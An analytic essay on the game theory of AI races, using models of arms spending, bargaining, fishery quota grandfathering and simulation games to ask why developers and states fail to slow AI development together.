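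Investors can find themselves in the same position. In *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997), the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained why well-informed traders don't always correct prices that are plainly wrong. Real traders mostly manage other people's money, and their clients judge them by recent results, so they can't always buy an underpriced share and wait, as traders do in textbooks. If the price falls further, the share is a better bargain, but the clients see a loss and withdraw their money, so the trader has to sell.

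Suppose a fund manager knows that a share now priced at $50 will be worth $100 in two years. She takes $100 of her clients' money, borrows another $100 and buys four shares. After a year the price falls to $25, so the shares are worth only what she owes, and the lender makes her sell. A year later the price reaches $100. If she had kept the shares, her clients would have had $300 after she repaid the loan, ignoring interest. She was right about the price and willing to wait two years, but the loan meant she couldn't keep the shares that long. Without it, she could have bought two shares and kept them until the price recovered, provided her clients didn't withdraw their money.

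### Falling behind while growing

An actor that restrains its AI development while a rival races can lose its place in a similar way. Suppose A and B start with equal strength, meaning whatever gives them influence, such as computing power, revenue or weapons. B races and grows 50% a year, while A restrains itself and grows 20%.

| Year | A's strength | B's strength | A relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|
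| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 2.25 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 3.38 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 5.06 | 0.41 |

Suppose also that an actor loses its influence over decisions once it has less than half its rival's strength, perhaps because its investors leave or the rival no longer needs its consent. A then loses its influence in year four, although it is twice as strong as when it started. Even if A cares about year six as much as it cares about today, it will have no influence over what happens then.

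The two actors stay equal whether both restrain themselves and grow 20% a year or both race, so neither is safer if both race than if both show restraint. Each is in danger if it restrains itself while the other races.

The cut-off of one half is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. If A kept its influence until its strength fell below a tenth of B's, it could hold back for ten years. Much of the disagreement about whether restraint is possible is about where this cut-off lies, and nobody has measured it for AI.

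### Impatience, survival and selection

An actor that races may be impatient, it may fear being eliminated, or it may have reached its position because it tends to race. Greater patience would address only the first of these, although people often call all three short-termism.

An impatient actor chooses a small gain now over a larger one later, like a player who cheats in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Longer terms of office or more patient shareholders might help such an actor.

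When an actor must keep its place to benefit later, patience can make it more likely to race. Suppose restraint gives an actor a benefit of 4 a year, while racing gives only 2 because it is expensive. An actor that restrains itself has a 70% chance each year of keeping its place, and one that races has a 95% chance. If its discount factor is 0.5, restraint is worth 4/(1 − 0.5 × 0.7), or about 6.2, and racing is worth 3.8, so the actor holds back. If its discount factor is 0.95, restraint is worth 11.9 and racing is worth 20.5, so it races. It switches to racing when its discount factor rises above about 0.83. An actor that cares more about the future has more to lose from elimination, so it will give up more today to avoid it.

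This happens only because the actor's chance of keeping its place depends on what it does. If that chance were 70% either way, the actor would do better to hold back at any discount factor.

The way leaders are selected can produce a race even if no leader changes strategy. Suppose cautious leaders run 90 out of 100 companies, and each year investors replace a quarter of them with ambitious ones. After five years, only about 21 cautious leaders are left. Slowing this down would require investors to choose differently, since making the remaining cautious leaders more patient would not keep them in their jobs.

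Leaders can lose power to rivals at home even when no foreign rival threatens them. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems*, a study of how states and empires form, argues that competition at home makes leaders maximise their resources however much competition there is from abroad. It questions the well-known theory that rulers extract more from their subjects when they need to pay for wars. If the study is right, a treaty that removed every foreign threat would still leave leaders with a reason to use AI to gain more power.

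### Arming just enough to be safe

Powell's 1993 article *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* examined how much a state has to give up to stay safe. In his model, two states repeatedly divide their income between consumption, which they value for itself, and arms, which they value only for protection or conquest. Each also decides whether to attack. When peace holds, each state buys just enough arms to deter the other from attacking and consumes the rest. Both would be better off if neither armed, but a state that disarmed alone would invite an attack.

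A simplified example shows why patience doesn't solve this problem either. Suppose B has an income of 1 a year, spends 0.2 of it on arms and consumes 0.8. To attack A, it must give up a full year's consumption. If it wins, it can consume 1.6 a year from then on, because it gains A's income and no longer needs to arm, though war damage destroys some income. If it loses, it gets nothing. B will leave A alone if its chance of winning is at most 0.5 divided by its discount factor.

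A patient rival is harder to deter because conquest brings losses now and gains later. If B's discount factor is 0.6, A is safe even if B would win 83% of the time, but if it is 0.9, A needs enough arms to keep B's chance of winning down to 56%.

But in the example, B still spends four fifths of its income on consumption. A survival constraint sets a minimum that a state must spend on power, and a state that spends more must have some other reason.

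### A race in which precautions cost time

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman applied similar reasoning to AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's safety level is also its probability of avoiding disaster, so a winner that chose 0.3 has a 70% chance of causing one.

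A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* stands for *enmity*. When *e* is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost would have an *e* close to 1 even without any hostility toward its rivals, so *e* can represent how much a team's survival depends on winning.

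If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and *e* is 0.5, so the leader's safety level is 0.6. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety level to just below 0.3, which would make its expected payoff slightly less than 0.3. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it has no reason to overtake.

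If *e* is 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3. The second team then gets nothing if the leader wins, so it would take almost any risk to finish first. With no lead, the leader takes no precautions and disaster is certain.

The table applies their formulas to a case where μ is 1, which means dropping all precautions can make up for the largest possible difference in capability.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows all of them |
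|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every column. Adding teams increases it here, but can reduce it when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Surprisingly, the danger is lowest when teams don't know whether they are ahead or behind, because a team that knows it has a close rival will cut corners, while one that doesn't know its position has less reason to gamble.

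These percentages are not forecasts, because the model covers a single race in which teams cannot respond to a rival's behaviour or decline to take part. But in the model, a large lead and a rival that could accept losing are two conditions that allow a leader to be careful.

### What competition does inside a state

Competition between states can also affect how governments treat their own people, as Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *Anarchy as Architect*, a paper on how such competition shapes states' internal structure. MacInnes presented related work at a 2025 workshop on what society might look like after AI surpasses people. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, MacInnes used past cases to argue that technological competition can sometimes press states to reduce protections for their citizens.

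The same pressure once worked in citizens' favour. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours a story he credits to Dafoe, in which Prussia began to educate its people in the 1700s because musket armies were defeating knights and poorly armed peasants. The elites resisted but had to give in to stay competitive. The chronology is loose, since firearms had made knights obsolete long before the 1700s, but the story fits the argument by Kulveit and colleagues that states look after the people they need. If so, competition could work against citizens once states need machines instead.

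Liam Patell of GovAI, an AI governance research group, replied to MacInnes at the same workshop. He used game theory to argue that competing states can settle into an equilibrium that preserves citizens' welfare under certain conditions, such as when there are only two of them. This may be because each of the two can see what the other spends and match any cut in welfare, so neither gains by cutting first. With many states, a government might fear that another state would always cut.

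*Technological Change and the International System*, which covers the past two hundred years, gives some support to the idea that the number of competing powers matters. It finds that states adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among more of them, apparently because they feared attack or coercion. Each power might therefore face less pressure in a world with two dominant AI powers than in a world with six.

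It is less clear which of these worlds we live in. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race towards AI that matches people at most tasks as a contest between the United States and China. But the companies inside those countries also compete with each other, and a government with only one foreign rival may still rely on several companies that each fear bankruptcy.

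### Power that wears out

*The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) treats power as an asset that shrinks without upkeep, as an army or a network of political allies does. If power works this way, an actor cannot build up enough of it and then stop, which makes restraint harder. In the model, players inherit a stock of power, lose some of it, and invest to add more. Adding power quickly takes disproportionately more investment than adding it slowly. The players then compete for resources, and each player's chance of winning depends on the gaps between its power and the others'.

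Closely matched players push each other to keep building up power, although neither gets ahead. Economists call this the *Red Queen effect*. The *discouragement effect* occurs when one player is far ahead. The laggard sees little point in trying to catch up, and the leader sees little need to pull further ahead.

A common formula for such contests shows both effects. The benefit of a little more power is proportional to a player's chance of winning multiplied by its chance of losing. For two equal players, this product is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If one has a 95% chance of winning, the product falls to 0.0475 for both, so each has much less reason to invest in more power.

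The formula also suggests why equality is fragile in larger groups. Among ten equal players, the figure for each is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. If one player's chance rises to 20%, its figure rises to 0.16 while the figure for each of the others falls to about 0.08, so the leading player now has the strongest reason to invest more. Papazyan proves that in large enough societies, unchecked competition concentrates power among a few players.

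Power could become concentrated among AI companies even if none of them ever faced bankruptcy. In the model, no player is eliminated, and even a player with no power keeps a small chance of winning. So concentrated power is not good evidence that the survival constraint is limiting what companies do.

The result may not apply to farsighted actors, because the players in Papazyan's model live for one period and leave their power to an heir. *Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan 2024), an earlier version of the work, reported that the main results still hold if players look ahead, but change if they are very patient.

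### Waiting until the danger arrives

Patience helps coordination more when parties only have to contribute to a common defence and can be sure of surviving if they do. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) studies a movement to stop AI from replacing people, split between those AI already harms, such as artists and actors, and those it may harm later. The second group could include today's elites, who may see little reason to spend money on somebody else's problem.

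In the model, this movement fights a series of battles against a movement that wants AI to replace people. A movement that splits into more parts can survive more defeats, but each part is weaker in battle. Suppose the pro-AI movement has two parts and twice the resources of its opponents. The opposition then wins a third of the time if it stays united, 20% of the time if it splits into two parts, and only 6% if it splits into four.

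A divided opposition sometimes does better than a united one. If the pro-AI movement had half its opponents' resources, a united opposition would win 76% of the time and one split into two would win 80%, because it could lose a battle and still win. But Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best when the threat is strong enough.

To unite, each member gives up something now for a better chance of victory, which would bring it a benefit every year afterwards. In the example with the stronger threat, uniting a movement split in two raises the chance of victory by about 13 percentage points. With a discount factor of 0.9, all the future benefits together are worth nine years of benefit today, so a member would give up as much as 1.2 years of benefit to unite the movement. With a discount factor of 0.5, it would give up only about 0.13 years.

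But this assumes that members who make sacrifices will still be around to enjoy the victory. Suppose that uniting also gives a member a 40% chance of losing its place before the movement wins. A newspaper might face such a risk if it refused to replace its writers while its competitors cut their costs. Its chance of enjoying a victory is then 0.6 × 1/3, or 20%, the same as if the movement had stayed divided. It would make a sacrifice and gain nothing, so it would have no reason to join even if it were perfectly patient.

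Park and Tegmark describe other reasons for members to stay out. Some underestimate the harm, and some expect to benefit if AI wins. Others think the outcome is already certain, so their help would make no difference. Each of these beliefs would excuse a powerful actor from contributing now.

Park and Tegmark's evidence for the model is suggestive at best, because they chose cases that fit it. In 2022 some digital artists thought the threat from AI was exaggerated and waited, and within a year image generators had improved greatly. In another case, packaging companies founded the anti-littering group Keep America Beautiful, which encouraged people to blame waste on individuals instead of on packaging. The model also lets any member veto the decision to unite, so nobody can stay out while the others contribute, which removes the free riding that Olson thought so important.

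### Why states do not spend everything on arms

In ordinary times, states have a lot of *slack*, meaning resources they can spend on things other than power without endangering their position. If survival always required states to put nearly everything into power, we would expect military spending to be much higher than it is. In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host Rob Wiblin pointed out that we do not spend 90% of economic output on military equipment. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put world military spending at 2.5% of output in 2024. States can spend far more when they think their survival is at stake, as the United States did at the height of the Second World War, when it spent more than a third of its output on defence.

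States also rarely disappear. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal found that violent state death, where one country takes over another by force, became much rarer after 1945. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and is still independent. A country can be far weaker than its neighbours and keep its government, which suggests the cut-off is often well below one half.

The history of industrialisation gives another reason to doubt that competition leaves nothing for other goals. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that Marx wrongly predicted a crisis because he didn't foresee how institutions would respond. The early industrial nations competed fiercely, yet democratic governments built welfare states, and wages are now far higher than in Marx's time.

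These welfare states are only limited evidence of slack, because healthy and educated workers also made their countries stronger. Spending on people who add little to a country's strength is a better test. Most rich countries spend more on public pensions than on their armed forces, although few retired people work or fight. But retired people vote, and workers support pensions because they expect to need them. If AI made most people as unnecessary to production as the retired are now, governments could still afford to support them, but whether they did would depend on politics.

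More worryingly, slack may last only until someone arrives who doesn't use any. At the workshop where MacInnes spoke, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether anyone could compete with what he called "Locusts", which *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* describes as those who want to use all resources to replicate as fast as possible. *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025) records his distinction between two ways good values can put an actor at a disadvantage. Developing and using AI more carefully may be slower or more expensive, and a moral rule may forbid an action that would bring an advantage. Better engineering could reduce the delay and expense of careful development, but an actor can't follow a moral rule and also gain the advantage of breaking it.

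Duvenaud agreed with Wiblin that pure competition is unusual, and he thinks history mostly lies between total coordination and total competition. Empires have risen and fallen, ant colonies stop growing when they produce traitors, and bodies spend resources on policing their own cells. A locust-like actor would also have to defeat everyone it frightened, who would have a strong reason to unite against it.

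AI companies probably have less room than states to give up short-term power. Few states disappear, but companies often fail, and one that depends on outside money may have to convince investors every year that it can win. The pressure to survive should be much weaker for a company that has profits from another business or an owner rich enough to cover its losses.

### How long an actor can hold back

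The example of A and B shows how much restraint different amounts of slack would allow. If they start out equal, A can grow 20% a year for three years and then match B's growth rate. It will stay at 51% of B's strength but keep its influence. If A grows at 20% for a fourth year, it will lose that influence.

A can hold back for longer if it starts with a lead. It can do so for six years if it starts out twice as strong as B, and for nine if it starts out four times as strong. A partial response from B also gives A more time. If the two start out equal and B slows down to 30% a year, A can hold back for eight years instead of three.

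A could also slow its growth by less but for longer. It would have to grow at about 34% a year to keep its say for six years from an equal start, and at about 40% to keep it for ten. An actor that says it cannot stop completely may still be able to slow down.

A must make these decisions without knowing B's exact strength. If A's estimate could be off by a factor of two, a measured ratio of 1 might really be 0.5, and even a short pause would then be dangerous. This uncertainty might lead a cautious leader to race even when its actual position was comfortable.

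Restraint is also the better choice for an actor that could live with its rival's victory if racing would not bring safety. Suppose A and B race for six years, and each year carries a 10% chance of a disaster that destroys everything they care about. They have about a 53% chance of avoiding disaster. Suppose that if A instead restrains itself and loses its say over the future, the yearly risk is 6%, which raises that chance to 69%. A should then hold back if a future decided by B would be worth at least 77% as much to A as one in which A kept its say.

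An actor that regards its rival's victory as almost as bad as a disaster would still race. In that case, the enmity between rivals, which Armstrong and colleagues include in their model, matters more than the size of the risk. If A fears that B would destroy or permanently exclude it, telling A that the race is dangerous may not be enough to stop it, because A thinks losing is dangerous too.

### Staying ahead in order to do good

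Actors who want AI to go well can use the survival constraint to justify racing, arguing that if they don't stay ahead now, less careful people will make the important decisions later. Park and Tegmark quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that if everyone of good conscience refused to build AI, the only people building it would be those who ignored that principle. They list this as an example of defeatism, since it could persuade people that resistance is pointless. But the argument may also be correct, because in the example of A and B, a careful A that holds back alone does nothing to stop B.

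However, joining the race can itself make disaster more likely. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with μ and *e* both at 1 and all capabilities known, two teams have a 67% chance of disaster and three have a 75% chance. Even a newcomer that doesn't win can increase the danger by finishing just behind the leader, because a leader with a smaller lead takes fewer precautions. The model gives all teams the same goals, so it leaves out the good that an unusually careful winner might do. For joining to be worthwhile, that good would have to outweigh the added pressure on the other teams.

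Duvenaud sees this tension in Workshop Labs, a company he advises. It plans to train AI assistants on people's own data, so that individuals would control and profit from the automation of their work. He told the founders that they could be good for the world in the way Anthropic is, as the company that calls its competitors reckless, but also bad in the same way, because they would be doing nearly the same thing. The founders were looking for a way to bind themselves to doing only the good, but Duvenaud said it was unclear what that could be.

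Such an argument is more likely to be a rationalisation if it could never lead to restraint. An actor that is behind can say it must catch up, one that is level can say it must not fall behind, and one that is ahead can say it must protect its lead. If an actor would use the argument to justify racing in all three positions, the conclusion doesn't depend on what survival requires. An actor that was really concerned about survival could say roughly how much power it needed, and would give up some of any lead beyond that to take precautions.

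Such an actor should also welcome restraint that everyone could verify, since equal restraint would leave it as strong relative to its rivals as equal racing. An actor that wants power for its own sake would be more likely to refuse, or to set conditions that nobody could meet. But an honest actor might also refuse if it thought the verification was too weak, so refusal does not prove bad faith.

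An actor's sincere belief that it must race is weaker evidence than we might expect. The students in Babcock and Loewenstein's experiments probably believed their own inflated estimates. Investors also prefer to back leaders who race, so among people who care about the dangers of AI, those who sincerely believe they must race are the most likely to be running companies. It would be better evidence if an actor promised, before it had a lead, to slow down once its lead reached a specific size, because an actor that only wanted to win would not want to keep that promise.

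## Building up power to win a larger share

Disputes over shares and the need for short-term power also make each other worse. Most rules for dividing the gains favour a party that would do well without a deal, so an actor that expects to negotiate has a reason to gather power first, even if its survival is secure. Its rivals then need more power too, both to protect their shares and to survive.

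### How much two parties spend before they bargain

Suppose A and B will divide 100 units. Before negotiating, each can spend money on strength, such as weapons, chips or lobbyists, and can't get that money back. They then divide the 100 in proportion to strength. If A spends *a* and B spends *b*, A receives 100*a*/(*a* + *b*) and is left with that amount minus *a*.

If both spent only 5, each would receive 50 and be left with 45. But A could then raise its spending to 17, receive 77 and be left with 60. B has the same incentive, so low spending doesn't last.

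A should keep spending until one more unit of strength brings it only one more unit of the prize. If A spends *a* and B spends *b*, an extra unit brings A about 100*b*/(*a* + *b*)². When both spend the same amount *g*, this comes to 25/*g*, which equals 1 when *g* is 25. Each party therefore spends 25, receives 50 and is left with 25. With B spending 25, A would be left with only about 23 if it spent 16 or 36 instead. Together the parties waste the equivalent of half the prize, and they still split the prize equally, as they would have if neither had spent anything.

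More parties waste more. By the same reasoning, four equal parties would spend 75 between them, and twenty would spend 95.

If a breakdown in the talks would destroy a fraction φ of the prize, and the parties would divide the rest in proportion to their strength, A's disagreement point is (1 − φ) × 100*a*/(*a* + *b*). An agreement saves the part that a breakdown would destroy, and the parties split it equally. If φ is 0.2, strength affects the division of only 80 units, so an extra unit of strength gains a party 20/*g* instead of 25/*g*, and each party spends 20. In general, each spends (1 − φ)100/4.

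| How the parties divide the 100 | Each spends | Each is left with |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to strength | 25 | 25 |
| By disagreement point, if a breakdown destroys 20% | 20 | 30 |
| By disagreement point, if a breakdown destroys 80% | 5 | 45 |
| Equal shares, fixed beforehand | 0 | 50 |

Each party receives 50 in every row, so the sharing rule affects only how much they waste on building strength before signing. A shared fear of disaster reduces this waste because there is less to win by force. However, the model leaves out the possibility that building strength makes disaster more likely, as rushed AI development might.

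The last row depends on the shares staying fixed. If a breakdown would destroy only 20 units, a party that had quietly built up nearly all the strength could get almost 80 by refusing its share of 50. If a breakdown would destroy 80, that party could get at most 20 by refusing, so it would have no reason to reject an equal split however strong it became. In this example, equal shares can hold without an enforcer if a breakdown would destroy at least half the prize.

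### Division rules that reward threats less

Parties that can't fix their shares in advance might still choose a rule for dividing the gains that rewards strength less. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) examines how much arming different bargaining solutions encourage. In its model, two parties claim the same land. Each splits its labour between producing goods and making guns, which raise its chance of winning a fight. The parties then divide the land by a rule they knew from the start.

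They compared the egalitarian rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and the equal-loss rule, which they call *equal sacrifice* because both parties give up the same amount. Identical parties each get half the land under all three rules, but they arm most under the egalitarian rule and least under equal sacrifice, so both are best off under equal sacrifice.

Under the egalitarian rule, a party gets its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus. If it makes a gun, its disagreement payoff rises and the surplus shrinks, but both parties share the loss from the smaller surplus. Under equal sacrifice, guns help their owner only indirectly, by lowering its rival's best possible payoff, and the labour used to make them lowers the owner's best possible payoff too.

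This ranking requires each extra piece of the prize to be worth less than the last. In the 100-unit example, every unit is worth the same, and all of these rules give the same division. For an example where the rules give different divisions, suppose that a share *s* is worth √*s* to its owner, so the whole prize is worth 1 and half is worth 0.71. The winner of a fight takes everything, and a party's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending on strength.

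| Rule | A's share if its chance of winning is 60% instead of 50% | Each spends on strength | Each is left with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| Equal sacrifice | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.56 |

The Nash rule would also give A about 0.61. Anbarci and colleagues left it out of their proofs because it is hard to compare with the others, but in their simulations it behaved much like the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule.

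Their proof covers only identical parties. When they simulated unequal parties, equal sacrifice was still better for both unless the differences were large, in which case no rule was best for both. A leading AI power and one far behind it might therefore disagree about which rule to use, even if they both wanted to limit the waste. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, which extends the model, finds that if the parties gain a lot from trading with each other, equal sacrifice or the egalitarian rule can support peace with no arming, but Nash bargaining always leads to some arming.

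Anbarci and colleagues suggest that when diplomats condemn threats, they may help maintain a norm that threats should count for little, which makes arming less rewarding. Their statements may have this effect even when they look hypocritical because their own countries are arming. *Bargaining versus Fighting* (Skaperdas, 2006) applies similar reasoning to the money that opponents in a lawsuit spend on litigation.

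### Why nobody wants to pay for the common benefit first

Parties that expect to bargain later may also invest too little in things that would make an agreement more valuable. Economists call this the *hold-up problem*. It arises when one party must invest in something useful mainly within a particular relationship before the parties have agreed on terms.

Suppose A could spend 40 on redesigning its data centres so that foreign inspectors could check them without seeing trade secrets. The redesign would make a treaty worth 60 more to A and B together, but would be useless without a treaty. Once A has spent the money, B can demand half of the 60. A would then get 30 and lose 10 overall, so it wouldn't invest, even though the two together would gain 20. A binding promise from B to pay half the cost would solve the problem, since each would then gain 10.

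The textbook case is Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors under an exclusive contract. When demand for cars rose sharply around 1920, Fisher Body supposedly used its position to extract better terms, and General Motors bought the whole company in 1926. Ronald Coase, after whom the Coase theorem is named, disputed this account.

Arming and hold-up together skew what parties spend money on. In the contest, the last unit that A spends on strength transfers 1 unit from B to A, so the pair gain nothing. A unit spent on inspections might produce 1.5 units for the pair, but A would keep only 0.75, so it would spend the unit on strength instead.

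### Fishing harder to earn a quota

Fisheries regulators face a similar race. To prevent overfishing, a government can cap the total catch and give each boat or company a quota, a share of that total. Most governments hand out such rights in proportion to past use, which is called *grandfathering*. A company that expects this has a reason to catch more before the quotas begin, even if it loses money on the extra fish.

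*Grandfathering with Anticipation* (Costello and Grainger, 2022) estimates how strong this incentive could be. It simulates a hypothetical quota system for the high seas, using satellite data on 4,898 fishing vessels. Without regulation, the stock in the model is 32 million tonnes of fish, which sell for $1,500 a tonne. If each tonne caught now also earns the vessel's owner quota worth $500 later, or $450 in today's terms, owners fish as if the price were $1,950. The stock then falls to 17.6 million tonnes, and the yearly catch falls from 4.8 to 3.4 million tonnes because fewer fish are left.

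Equal quotas would give companies no reason to catch more, but might attract newcomers who wanted their own quota. In the simulation, everyone is certain that quotas are coming. If companies thought the chance was 50%, their incentive to catch more would be half as strong.

These numbers are simulated, so they don't show that a race of this size has happened. In one real case that Costello and Grainger mention, fishing in an area more than doubled after officials announced that it would become a marine reserve. But those boats were trying to fish before a ban took effect, not to earn a quota. The European Union's carbon market is a closer match. The EU announced it in 2001 and handed out permits in 2005 according to emissions between 2001 and 2004, which may have encouraged companies to pollute more in the meantime.

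American regulators try to prevent such races by announcing a *control date*, after which fishers' activity may not count towards a quota. The National Marine Fisheries Service (2013) announced one for trawlers in the western Gulf of Alaska to "discourage speculative entry". The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Description of Control Dates for PFMC Fisheries* (2024) lists another, from June 2014, for boats that catch swordfish and thresher sharks in drift nets. The notices are good evidence that regulators expect fishers to race for quota, but they don't show how many would have raced without them.

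A control date works best if it has already passed when fishers hear about it. In *Allocation and Uncertainty*, the legal scholar Jonathan Nash recommends using a period before the government announces its plan. NOAA Fisheries' *Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Establish a Control Date*, published on 25 August 2025, proposed a control date of 11 February for boats that take paying anglers out for summer flounder and other fish.

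However, the choice of years also determines who gets what. The National Research Council's *Sharing the Fish* (1999) explains that counting only the last two years favours newcomers, while a ten-year average favours people who have fished for a long time, including some who have since stopped.

### When everyone expects a freeze on AI

A treaty that froze AI developers at their current ranks would favour whoever was ahead, as the battleship limits of 1922 favoured the largest navies. Developers who expect such a treaty have a reason to advance as fast as they can before it takes effect.

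Suppose A has 30 units of computing power and B has 20, and a treaty would let each keep whatever it has on the day the treaty starts. If B buys 10 more units first, it will be level with A for as long as the treaty lasts. A can restore its lead by buying 15. The ratio is then the same as before, but the two sides keep 75 units under the treaty instead of 50. If more computing power means more danger, the world would be less safe than if they had signed before buying more, even if everyone obeys the treaty.

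B may sprint even if it thinks a freeze is unlikely. Suppose being level with A is worth 2 a year to B, the freeze would last ten years, and B's discount factor is 0.9. Parity under a freeze is worth about 11.7 to B today. If the sprint costs B 3 more than the chips would otherwise be worth to it, B should sprint whenever it thinks a freeze is more than 26% likely. Campaigners for a freeze could therefore speed up the race by persuading governments that a freeze is coming.

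An early baseline date would weaken this incentive. Negotiators could announce that only the computing power each party had last year will count, so that chips bought since then can't raise anyone's limit. The date would help even if nobody fully trusted it. If B thinks there is a 50% chance that the negotiators will keep to the date, it should sprint only if it thinks a freeze is more than 51% likely.

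But a baseline date has to be more credible than the dates in the fisheries notices, which aren't binding. The National Marine Fisheries Service (2025) states that the council responsible for a fishery may later use different criteria or take no action. A laggard that was catching up would also object to any date when it had been further behind, so the parties could end up arguing over the date instead of their shares.

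Measurement is another difficulty. Costello and Grainger note that a past baseline is useful only if somebody was measuring at the time, and they suspect that most resource users already know quotas might come. AI companies could probably show records of the chips they had bought, but they would find it much harder to reconstruct how good their unreleased systems were on a given day. If the baseline counted only chips, companies could speed up their research instead.

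Jonathan Nash suggests that once people have learned to anticipate grandfathering, governments should vary the criteria at random within limits, so that nobody knows which kind of buildup would win a larger share. This might work for a government regulating its own fishers, but rival powers would probably each suspect the other of rigging the draw.

Costello and Grainger propose *reverse grandfathering*, in which the heaviest past users receive the smallest free quotas. Companies would then have a reason to hold back before the rules took effect. But heavy users may turn down the free quota and carry on as before. In one version of the simulation, which had a penalty for past catch but no basic quota for everyone, all 4,898 fishers did better by refusing. Adding a basic quota persuades many of them to accept, but the most productive fishers are the most likely to refuse. In AI, the leaders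 would be the most likely to refuse. They could reject the whole treaty, whereas a fishing company that refused its free quota would still have to buy one.

### Whether a sprint would scare off the other side

One objection is that a party that wants a deal should avoid building up power quickly and visibly. If B doubles its computing power just before the talks, A may conclude that B is trying to win outright, or that it will break any agreement it signs. If A then abandoned the talks, B's stronger bargaining position would not win it a larger share.

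In the contest model, whether this danger would stop a party from sprinting depends on how much of the prize a breakdown would destroy. Suppose A and B have both kept their spending down to 1, and A considers raising its own to 5. If a breakdown would destroy 20% of the prize, the extra strength leaves A about 22.7 better off, while an agreement adds only 10 to A's disagreement payoff. A therefore gains from sprinting even if doing so is certain to ruin the talks. If a breakdown would destroy 80%, the same sprint brings A only about 2.7, while an agreement adds 40. Sprinting would then leave A worse off if it cut the chance of a deal by more than about 7 percentage points.

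So the objection is strong when the actor considering a sprint believes that failing to reach a deal would be catastrophic, and weak when it expects to do fairly well without one. A leader who doubts the dangers of AI would have little reason to worry about trust. Even for one who takes them seriously, the model leaves out some temptations to sprint. A party might sprint in secret and hope that nobody finds out until the shares are settled. And a laggard could argue that the leader won't bargain seriously until it faces a stronger rival, in which case a sprint might make a deal more likely.

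Rivals also can't easily tell why a company is sprinting. The same chips could help it get a larger share of a future agreement, stay in business if there is no agreement, or win the race outright, and the safest assumption for its rivals is that it wants to win outright. An early baseline date would make its motives clearer, because chips bought after that date couldn't increase its share. If it kept buying them much faster than its business required, its rivals would have more reason to think that it didn't expect a deal or didn't want one.

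## Attempts by AI companies and governments to slow down together

In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that AI was advancing too fast and that they ought to slow down together, much as Grace had imagined. By early October they had promised to let in outside inspectors and auditors, but had not set a common limit on how fast anyone could develop AI. Their proposals, and their actions when restraint would have meant giving something up, can help us judge the possible explanations for failures to coordinate.

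| If the obstacle is | We would expect powerful actors to |
|---|---|
| A dispute over shares | Agree on slowing down, but back terms that suit their own position |
| Weak enforcement | Offer to slow down once someone can catch and punish cheats |
| The need for power now | Slow down only while they are ahead, or only if their rivals do |
| Disbelief in the danger | Refuse even when restraint would cost them little |
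| Commercial self-interest | Support whatever costs them little or costs their rivals more |

The same behaviour often fits several rows. A company that asks for inspections may fear that rivals will cheat, fear falling behind, or just want to look responsible. The most useful cases are those where an actor gives up something valuable or refuses to make a small sacrifice.

### Forty-three rehearsals

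Before 2026, the closest thing to an experiment was Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about a race to advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what three facilitators learned from running 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

Four teams play the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each two-year turn, a team can take two policy actions it makes up and decide what AI research to fund. The teams commit to their choices before they see anyone else's, and they can keep some choices secret. A facilitator then works out what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. Research leads through four levels to AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each team has its own conditions for winning, but if anyone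 deploys an unsafe system at the top level, the game usually ends badly for everyone.

Most games turned into races, and only a few produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. When players reached an agreement, the facilitator asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and made cheating harder if the players had put effort into verification. Usually at least one party with large research resources cheated. Players running companies spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but often neglected it in their own research. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait because of safety concerns, but no team ever took it.

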